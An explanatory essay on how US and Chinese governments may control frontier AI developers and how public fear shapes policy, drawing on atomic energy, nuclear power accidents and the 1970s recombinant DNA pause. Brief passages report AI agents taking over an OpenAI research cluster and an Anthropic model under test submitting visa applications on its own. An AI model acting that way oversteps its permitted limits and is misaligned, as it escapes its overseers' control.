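# Government control, public fear and who decides how advanced AI is built

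## What governments can control, and how public fear reaches them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, and the governments of the United States and China are increasingly involved in deciding what those companies may sell, to whom and on what terms. Much of the argument about where this leads depends on the claim that state control and public fear will shape how advanced AI develops, who controls it, and so whether it helps or harms people.

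The claim bundles together three ideas that could each be true or false separately:

- **Governments can steer AI development.** A developer (a company or state body that trains frontier models) builds or releases something different because of what a government did.
- **Public fear moves governments.** Officials act because people are afraid, and would have acted later or differently if people had been calm.
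- **The identity of the controller decides the outcome.** The same technology does more good or more harm depending on who makes the decisions about it.

A government could steer AI firmly for military reasons while voters paid no attention, and a frightened public could win a law that barely affects developers. The idea about who controls a technology is the hardest to test, because a technology usually has one controller at a time and nobody can see what another would have done with it.

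### What it takes to build frontier AI

In the United States, talk of a government takeover usually concerns OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, the four developers named in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Meta also trains large models. China has a larger number of private and partly private developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba.

To make a frontier model, a developer buys or rents a very large number of specialised chips, houses and powers them in data centres, and pays scarce researchers to run the training. This is very expensive. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

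Chips are the AI input that governments can control most easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: officials can detect large collections of chips, keep chips from particular buyers, measure how many there are and how powerful they are, and do much of this at a few bottlenecks in the supply chain. Developers also need chips to serve a trained model to millions of users, so a government that controls chips has some control over how models are used.

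American export licensing can control chip sales precisely, but it does not always control who uses the chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe government records that list nearly 880,000 chips approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. But Chinese developers could also rent time on restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department did not issue a rule against this until November.

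Data centres and power lines stay in one place, so they are easy to regulate. A town can refuse a building permit, and a state can tax the site or set terms for its connection to the grid. Governments can also easily supply or withhold money. India, for example, gives domestic developers public funds and computing capacity. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) cites reports that the government may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return.

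Skilled staff are harder to control than chips. A government can withhold visas or demand security clearances, but researchers who dislike the new management after a takeover can resign. The Cairo Review gives this as one reason why Beijing steers its developers but has so far left them formally independent, even though it has far more coercive power over its companies than Washington has. If a seized developer lost its best staff, it could fall behind even with all the state's chips.

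A government can forbid the export of trained weights or take a copy for itself, but it can also easily lose control of them. A stolen copy works as well as the original, and nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) after its release. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says he thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

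### The levers

A lever is a legal or economic tool a government can use to change what a developer does. The table ranks the American levers by legal force, from weakest to strongest.

| Lever | How it works | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Officials ask or warn, and companies make voluntary pledges. | The president and his staff |
| Procurement terms | An agency that buys AI writes conditions into the contract, or stops buying. | Federal agencies, above all the Pentagon |
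| Disclosure and audit law | A statute makes developers report tests and incidents, or admit outside auditors. | Congress and state legislatures; agencies and courts enforce it |
| Export control | A legal limit stops companies from giving goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. | The Commerce Department, under the president |
| Pre-release approval | A developer may not release a model until a government has examined it. | Congress could create it by law; the White House runs a voluntary version |
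| Emergency production powers | The government puts its own orders first, or pays firms to expand. | The president, under an act that Congress must renew |
| Part ownership | The state acquires shares, with or without votes, board seats or a veto. | The president and agencies negotiate; Congress controls the money |
| Full ownership | The state takes over a company or its assets (nationalisation). | Congress would have to authorise it, and courts would hear the challenges |

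State and local governments lack most of these levers, though their hold on land, taxes and electricity gives them others.

In practice, the strength of these powers often differs from this ranking. Export controls cover foreign nationals as well as goods shipped abroad, so a developer that cannot tell which of its users are foreign may have to withdraw a model from everyone. The controls can also take effect quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October 2026 that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a model whose safeguards someone had bypassed. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that he called such controls an appropriate way to keep companies in line.

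Threats like this make persuasion stronger than it looks. Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up that month to coordinate AI policy. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), but a company that signs a "voluntary" agreement with it knows what else the government could do. The libertarian Cato Institute's essay *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* suggests this may be jawboning, in which officials use pressure to get what no law entitles them to demand.

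The emergency powers come from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize federal contracts, and Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII includes a power to gather information, which the Biden administration used in 2023 to make developers report on training and safety tests.

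It is unclear how much power Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government over AI. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two powers. The first, which is used routinely, lets the government get the same product as other customers sooner. The second, to force new contracts on a company or allocate its services on the president's conditions, is largely untested. Lawyers disagree over whether it would let the government demand a product that the company does not make. By default, companies may refuse orders for items they do not supply, and courts have grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes. Rozenshtein adds that a credible threat may be enough to make a company comply, since defying a formal order risks criminal penalties. The Pentagon made this threat to Anthropic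 in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

Congress can widen or narrow these powers. Most of them were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but they seem to still be in force, because Trump invoked the act for oil production on 22 October (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). A House bill that a committee backed 41 to 0 would limit Title I orders to declared emergencies and disasters. The original act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953 (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so a president would need some other authority to seize a developer.

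Part ownership has so far not given governments much control over companies. In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel and became its largest single shareholder. It paid largely with grants it had already promised the company, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. Klaassen counts 40 companies with such stakes and calls the stakes bids for control. But the Intel deal gave the government no board seat or information rights, and the government agreed to vote with the board, as Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026) points out. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it brings, since a much smaller "golden share", a holding that carries a veto, could give a state more say.

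The president holds most of the powers that work quickly. Cato objects that he can use them without meeting a clear threshold or publishing his reasons, which leaves a company with nothing to appeal against. That is probably overstated for some of these powers, since Rozenshtein expects a developer facing a Defense Production Act order to ask a court to block it within days. The argument for loose powers is that they let the government act quickly in an emergency. The Cairo Review sees a drawback there too, because officials without a settled procedure end up improvising one in the middle of a crisis.

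Soft nationalisation is the usual name for growing state influence over private developers through contracts, licences, security rules or equity stakes, without full ownership. A government that keeps adding such controls may never need to buy a developer out. The Cairo Review predicts that this will happen in stages in the United States. The government would first demand to see what developers are doing, then require its consent for some training and releases, then build the models into military and intelligence work. It would seize developers only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. A June 2026 executive order was much more limited. It set a voluntary 30-day window for officials to examine models before release and explicitly rejected licensing. Even so, some AI executives reportedly now believe that the government expects early access.

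### From fear to policy

In the simplest case, something alarming happens, journalists report it, public opinion shifts, people vote or attend planning meetings, and a legislature or executive acts. Public fear can be lost or misdirected at any of these steps.

Some information about AI does not reach the public. Wiblin complains that the full story of how AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster has still not come out. The Cairo Review calls it unwise for the US government to keep its own evaluations of models classified.

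People who worry about AI worry about different things. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that "AI and data centers" weighed heavily on their choice, a phrase that covers both electricity bills and rogue software. A politician can respond to these voters with a promise about bills. Seven technology companies had already signed a voluntary pledge in March to pay for the power plants and infrastructure that their data centres need, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The pledge may be good policy, but it doesn't address what AI models can do.

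The midterm elections gave Democrats 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, but a bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, thinks an AI bill could probably find 60 senators, but he doubts that a strong one could survive a veto at today's level of concern. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Congress can still attach provisions to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, and it can make executives testify under oath.

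Fear can also lead governments to act without pressure from voters. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications in October 2026, according to a State Department spokesman, and that the incident prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first "action". Nobody had voted or protested, and if anyone was frightened, it was officials, so the incident is weak evidence for a claim about public fear.

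Companies and officials can also use public fear of AI for their own ends, but that is not evidence of whether the danger is real. Michael has questioned the motives of AI companies that call for regulation, saying they want the government to stop them so that rivals don't get there first. If such companies shaped the rules to suit themselves, that would be regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain. Cato worries instead that a president could declare a model dangerous to punish its maker for political bias.

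A severe enough shock could lead frightened governments to adopt bad policy. Wiblin expects that after a disaster, the typical legislator involved would know much less about AI than today's specialists, the public would want a simple message, and hurting AI companies might become a goal in itself. He therefore wants people to draft good legislation beforehand.

Governments also act on AI for reasons that have little to do with fear of it. In late 2026, a push in Congress to tighten chip exports grew stronger because of a scandal over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a customer in Singapore suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. Supporters of the push were worried about espionage and Chinese power. A policy that follows public anxiety about AI may have had some other cause, so its timing is weak evidence that the anxiety led to it.

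### Fear of the technology and distrust of its owners

Kalash lists jobs, misinformation and surveillance among people's worries about AI. The list also includes concentrated wealth and the influence of "unelected technology executives", which are complaints about people rather than the technology. Ackerman (2026) combines the two kinds of worry in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, where he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

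Fear of the technology and distrust of its owners call for different remedies. People who fear the technology should want tests, delays or a ban whoever owns the company, while people who distrust the owners may be happy with the same technology in other hands. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, the business professor Kim gives the example of Henry Ford's 1921 bid for a government dam and factories on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down, and the later creation of the Tennessee Valley Authority extended public control over the region's power. As Kim tells it, the dispute was over who should have the dam, not whether hydroelectricity was dangerous.

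Giving the public a stake in AI companies to remedy distrust can make the technology less safe. Kalash warns that a state may become less willing to investigate a company it partly owns or to hold it liable for harm. He would put any public stake in a separate fund with little or no voting power.

Other people distrust the state more than the companies. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs, and that AI is the latest example. Critics of this kind think nationalisation risks concentrating power in a few people whose decisions others cannot check or reverse. Ackerman objects to private ownership for a similar reason, that it would give the technology to people whom nobody can stop.

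### Four questions for each case

Atomic energy in the 1940s and an AI model in 2026 have little in common as technologies, but the same questions apply to the fight over each:

1. What did people fear: the technology, or those in charge of it?
2. Which lever did the government use, and on what authority?
3. Who gained the power to decide?
4. What changed in the technology: what did its makers build, release, delay or drop as a result?

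## Atomic energy: a state monopoly, then public opposition

The American government built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a wartime programme that the army ran with public money and kept secret from most of Congress. When the war ended in August 1945, the state already owned the country's reactors, bomb factories and bombs. The first political fight over atomic energy was therefore about which part of the state should control it, and whether to share it with anyone else.

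*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a widespread fear in late 1945 and 1946 that the next major war would be atomic and would wipe out cities and kill millions. Many people also expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines, so they wanted someone trustworthy to control it rather than a simple ban.

### Soldiers or civilians

In October 1945 the army's allies in Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit and imposed heavy penalties for leaks. Senior scientists supported it, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Most rank-and-file atomic scientists opposed it and organised against it. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Liberals generally backed civilian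 control, while Republicans and conservatives preferred military control.

Both sides used the issue of secrecy for political advantage, sometimes against their own principles. Just after the bombings of Japan, the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and was obsessive about security, supported publication to justify the expense and to mark the limits of what people could say. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Opponents of secrecy then complained that the army had revealed too much. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, these critics wanted to discredit military management.

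McMahon's side secured civilian control of atomic energy but lost much of the argument about secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946, while Congress was still working on the bill, and a section that McMahon had headed "dissemination of information" became "control of information". President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August.

The act set up the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. At the start of 1947 it took over the army's laboratories and factories. A military committee could object to its decisions, but the president settled any dispute.

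The government also became the sole owner of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that could make it. It took title to whatever private owners held and compensated them. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making bombs or fissile material.

The act created a category of information called "restricted data", which covered making weapons, producing fissile material and using it to generate power. Anything in this category was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government, and it stayed secret until the commission released it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". A court could impose the death penalty on someone who passed it on intending to injure the United States. The act also cut Britain off from this information, although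 British scientists had helped to build the bomb.

The campaigners of 1946 won civilian control of atomic energy, but this did not prevent a nuclear arms race. The commission worked mainly on weapons, and the world's stock of them grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The first American power station built only to supply civilians with nuclear electricity did not open until 1957. Under military control, the United States might have built even more bombs, or used them in Korea, but nobody can know that.

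### The offer to give the monopoly away

While Congress argued about the domestic law, other American officials were considering handing atomic energy to the United Nations, a much more radical step.

The idea of international control predates the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. That September the science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years and that excessive secrecy could start an arms race. In November 1945 Bush proposed sharing basic science first, then introducing inspections, and finally converting the American bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes took up a modified version after finding that the bomb was not helping him get concessions from Moscow. In December Stalin agreed to a UN commission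 on atomic energy, and Byrnes needed a detailed American proposal.

He gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority and would soon chair the new Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer led the consultants who wrote most of the plan. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 assumed that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors visiting national plants would have to judge a government's intentions.

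The report proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made fissile material. It would also do research, including research on weapons, because otherwise its staff might not know enough to recognise a threat. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into bombs.

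The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the scheme collapsed, each country could seize the plants on its own soil, and none would have a decisive lead. The United States would hand over its knowledge and factories in stages, with the bombs last. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the plan relied on transparency rather than immediate punishment, so it could work only if Washington and Moscow cooperated.

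Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present it. Baruch knew little about atomic energy but was acceptable to Congress and to conservatives. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he made four important changes:

1. Private companies would do the mining and refining, and the international authority would own only the activities that were potentially dangerous to world security.
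2. No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.
3. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
4. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had revealed anything comparable.

He presented the plan on 14 June 1946 as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made the opposite proposal, under which every country would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could verify that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Historians believe that Moscow made the proposal for propaganda and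 never expected Washington to accept it.

### Why it failed

The Soviet Union had substantial objections to the Baruch Plan. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, made the same point by comparing the plan to a card game. He said the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Foreign inspectors could also locate targets for a preventive attack. America's allies dominated the UN, so the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice.

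In December 1946 ten countries voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The hardest to fix seems to be the conflict between transparency and security. Inspections open enough to reassure Washington that there was no secret Soviet programme would have exposed enough to frighten Moscow. The order of the steps raised a similar problem. Because only one side had bombs, any sequence would have left someone vulnerable partway through.

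Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a deal very much. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima. American officials saw theirs as a cheap counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and most expected to keep the monopoly for years. By mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for show. Baruch spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto. Several critics pointed out that the veto was irrelevant, because if a country broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could go to war whatever the Council said.

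Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved Baruch's plan, and that only very different circumstances would have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or rough military parity between the two powers. They also warn that this is a single historical case and that the Soviet side of it is thinly documented. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be good for humanity. That lesson is true but incomplete, because it suggests the two sides were equally placed, when the plan asked the Soviet Union to give something up first.

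Public fear helped make the proposal possible. In 1946 a terrified public that had just lived through a world war took seriously a plan for an international body to own every uranium mine, which would normally have seemed absurd. But the same public believed there was an "atomic secret" that would let anyone who learned it build a bomb. Scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already public and that the hard part was industrial, but this made little difference. People who feared the bomb wanted to share control of it, those who feared losing the secret wanted to keep the secret guarded, and many people feared both. Several American generals went further and favoured a preventive war on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one.

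The monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, surprising most American intelligence and military planners, and Britain, France and China followed. Governments eventually agreed on a much narrower arrangement. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency of 1957 as a weaker body that carried out "partial measures", and suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

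### What Congress opened in 1954

By 1954 secrecy protected less, since the Soviet Union and Britain both had bombs and reactors. American companies wanted to enter the business, and President Eisenhower had offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear power.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own and run reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, while weapons remained entirely with the state. Firms could also patent non-military inventions and get access to restricted data with a security clearance. The commission could share civilian technology with friendly countries. It kept ownership of the fuel, which it leased to operators, until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

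Even then, companies hesitated because insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money above what private insurance would pay. Government research had also produced the main American reactor design, which began as an engine for submarines. Private firms owned the power stations, but the state had paid for much of what made them possible.

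The 1954 Act also made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics thought this invited regulatory capture, and Congress eventually agreed. In 1974 it abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Orders fell before the accident

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. But the accident frightened the public, and for decades no American utility ordered a reactor that it later completed.

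Reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, then only 13 in the next four years combined. They eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they had ordered after 1973.

The obvious explanation is financial. Before the 1973 oil shock, American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year, and utilities ordered power stations expecting this to continue. Growth then roughly halved. Interest rates also rose, which hurts nuclear power more than most alternatives because nearly all of the cost comes before the plant sells any electricity.

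Costs had also been climbing for years. Reactors begun in 1966 and 1967, most of which were running well before 1979, cost about twice their original estimates, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost nearly four times their estimates. Construction took about six years for plants that opened in the early 1970s and more than ten for many that opened in the 1980s.

But public fear may still have contributed to the rise in costs, because it also came before the accident. In 1971 opponents of a plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced regulators to study environmental effects much more thoroughly, which slowed licensing. California barred new reactors in 1976 until the federal government had a way to dispose of the waste. The following year police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at the site of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. Rules that opponents had fought for probably caused some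 of the rise in costs before 1979, but it is hard to say how much, since reactors were also getting bigger and engineers were discovering real problems with them.

Three Mile Island clearly made things worse for half-built plants. Regulators stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, then demanded extensive changes, some of which meant tearing out finished work. Owners were paying interest on billions of dollars throughout. The accident had exposed poor training and confusing control rooms, so even a calm regulator would have demanded some changes.

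The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a clearer case of fear stopping a reactor. After 1979, regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each plant. Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate Long Island safely and refused to take part in a plan. The utility finished the plant for about $6 billion and tested it at low power, but never ran it commercially. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar. Although the county had no authority over reactor safety, its control of its own police and roads was enough to stop the plant.

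### Chernobyl, and why countries reacted differently

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse. It spread radioactive material across Europe and forced the Soviet authorities to evacuate more than 100,000 people that year. Again, reactor construction had begun to decline before the accident. Builders around the world started work on more than 40 reactors in 1976, but only about 20 in 1985. By 1990 the number was in single figures.

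Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and the country had closed its last reactors by 1990. France had large anti-nuclear protests too, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died. But the French utility was state-owned, the central government had decided on a huge building programme after the oil shock, and local authorities and courts had few chances to stop it. France kept building and was soon getting about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors.

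The effect of public fear depended heavily on who had the power to refuse a project. In the United States, a utility needed federal licences, state approval for its prices and cooperation from the county, and each of these gave opponents a chance to intervene. France's programme supplied cheap, clean electricity, which counts in favour of central control. The Soviet Union also had central control, but its officials kept known faults in the Chernobyl reactor design from the plant's operators.

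### Germany's exit, and what it cost

The best-studied policy response to nuclear fear is Germany's phase-out of nuclear power after the meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity, but after Fukushima it closed eight almost at once and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* notes that the only politicians who opposed the decision wanted a faster phase-out.

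Germany's nuclear exit had causes older than the Fukushima accident. The country's anti-nuclear movement was decades old, and an earlier government had legislated for a slower exit in 2002. After the accident, Merkel restored and accelerated a policy she had only just weakened. Without the accident she would almost certainly have kept the reactors open for longer, so this is about as direct an example as one could find of public fear deciding a technology's fate. Parliament used the strongest legal tool available, a statute ending the right to operate, and the state later agreed to pay the owners about €2.4 billion in compensation.

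In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of the closures by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They used hourly data on how Germany's power stations operated and a machine-learning model to estimate which stations would have run, then put a value on the difference, including the harm from air pollution. They found that coal-fired power and imports had replaced most of the lost output.

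Between 2011 and 2017, Germany added more than enough wind, solar and hydroelectric power to replace the reactors it closed. If it had kept the reactors, the new renewables could have replaced coal instead. Grist reports that Germany would then have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity.

The working-paper version of the study estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The published version estimates the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from those deaths.

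Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha say that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think that avoiding the risk was worth that much. A rough calculation supports them. If a disaster cost €500 billion, the closures would break even only if the roughly ten reactors shut by 2017 had between a 1-in-170 and a 1-in-60 chance of causing one each year. By 2011 there had been two such disasters in roughly 15,000 reactor-years, which suggests a chance of about 1 in 750 a year for ten reactors. German plants were probably safer than average, which would make the chance even lower.

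Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Grist that the study's answer was obvious, since everyone already knew that coal was worse than nuclear power. He thought the important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have in the long run. The study also assumes that renewables would have grown as they did even if the reactors had stayed open. If the promise to leave nuclear power helped make Germans willing to pay for wind and solar, keeping the reactors would have meant fewer renewables and a smaller benefit.

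The death toll is also uncertain. Pineda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimate about 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of avoidable greenhouse gas emissions. Spread over the years since 2011, the deaths come to a few hundred a year, well below 1,100.

Even the lower figure far exceeds any plausible estimate of the deaths the closed reactors would have caused. Germans feared a rare, spectacular nuclear accident, and their government reduced that risk by prolonging air pollution, which routinely kills people without making the news. Stephen Jarvis told Grist that the German debate had mostly been about electricity prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best".

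### How far the analogy with AI holds

People who want to control AI through its physical inputs often compare chips to uranium, because both are hard to produce and fairly easy to trace. They tend not to mention that controlling uranium didn't work very well in the 1940s. The United States secretly tried to corner the world's high-grade supply, and Groves was confident that the Soviet Union could not make do with the uranium it had, but he underestimated both that uranium and Soviet industry.

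Secret nuclear programmes were also hard to detect. Zaidi and Dafoe think that nuclear activity is easier than AI to verify from outside, because tests and missile deployments are visible. But a country can test a bomb only after building one, so a test can't reveal a secret programme before it has succeeded.

The analogy between atomic energy and AI fails most seriously on copying. Soviet spies obtained a great deal of information from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and factories, and one historian estimates that its programme cost more than the American one. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. In this respect, the public's mistaken belief in an atomic secret that someone could simply steal describes AI much better than it described the bomb.

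Atomic energy also differed from AI in who owned it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took almost nothing from private owners, because the government had paid for nearly everything. The Act could make a whole field secret because most of the leading American experts had already been working for the government. Private companies built frontier AI, drawing on researchers from many countries and a large published literature, and businesses everywhere now depend on it. A government that tried to copy the 1946 Act would have to compensate investors, keep the services running and classify ideas that people abroad already know.

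The dangers also differ. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the risk of AI accidents is more theoretical and can sound fantastic. In that respect, AI is closer to gene splicing in the 1970s, when scientists raised the alarm over a danger nobody had seen. Extra warheads also add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so rivals may find it harder to agree to stop.

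### Will AI end up in state hands anyway?

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that governments will take control of AI, as they always have with technologies that are useful in both war and commerce and that change the balance of power between states. In a dispute in early 2026, the US government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a company from certain government work. Grogan sees the dispute as one sign of a change that was already happening. He argues that a state cannot let a private company's terms of use determine what its military may do.

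Grogan also makes the less familiar argument that open-weight models help governments take control. An agency that holds a model's weights can run it on its own machines, so it doesn't depend on a supplier that could withdraw the model or go bankrupt. He expects AI to split permanently into a commercial branch and a classified one, and the classified branch to have capabilities that outsiders cannot see or measure.

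The first problem is that atomic energy moved in the opposite direction. It began as a state monopoly, and after eight years Congress opened part of it to private firms. It is therefore not an example of a government taking a mature industry from its owners, which is what moving AI into state hands would mean. Proposals for a new Manhattan Project have the same problem, since the original had no powerful companies to absorb.

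Open weights also weaken the argument as much as they help it. If a model good enough for the Pentagon is free to download, every other government and a great many private groups can have it too. The Pentagon would have a valuable independent supply, but not the exclusive possession that made the atomic monopoly worth fighting over.

Grogan's prediction of a split is more convincing, and it resembles the settlement of 1954 much more than that of 1946. In 1954 the state kept the weapons and private firms got the power stations, with licences and public subsidies. Governments could similarly build or commission military AI systems in secret and regulate commercial ones, without seizing any company. Such a split has a drawback. After 1954, Americans could take a utility to court or refuse to join an evacuation plan, and those fights helped to stop the building of power stations, but they had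 no comparable way to object to the weapons, which were far more dangerous.

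## Recombinant DNA: a research pause and a city's citizen panel

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually put the result into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and may also make the protein the new gene codes for.

Recombinant DNA techniques were developed in university laboratories in the early 1970s, and the scientists who used them were the first to fear them. They usually worked with *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that has some strains that live in the human gut. An altered strain might escape, settle in people and pass its new genes to other bacteria. Genes for antibiotic resistance could then make infections harder to treat, and genes from tumour viruses might spread cancer, though nobody had seen any of this happen.

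### The scientists' pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist on Long Island, telephoned to object that the hybrid could end up in bacteria that live in people's intestines. Berg consulted other scientists and put off moving the hybrid into *E. coli*, one such bacterium. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, for most of the controversy, so he was well informed but not neutral.

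By 1973 splicing DNA had become much easier. That June, scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. Meanwhile, other laboratories were asking for plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria. Some wanted them for the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, and he was "really shocked", according to Time's *Doomsday*.

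In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), known as the Berg letter, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year. Its eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

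No government ordered this moratorium, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as universally observed. Scientists probably found it easier to comply because the field was small, much of its money came from the NIH, and the letter banned only a short list of experiments until a meeting a few months away.

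### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 molecular biologists from 13 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose whom to invite. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

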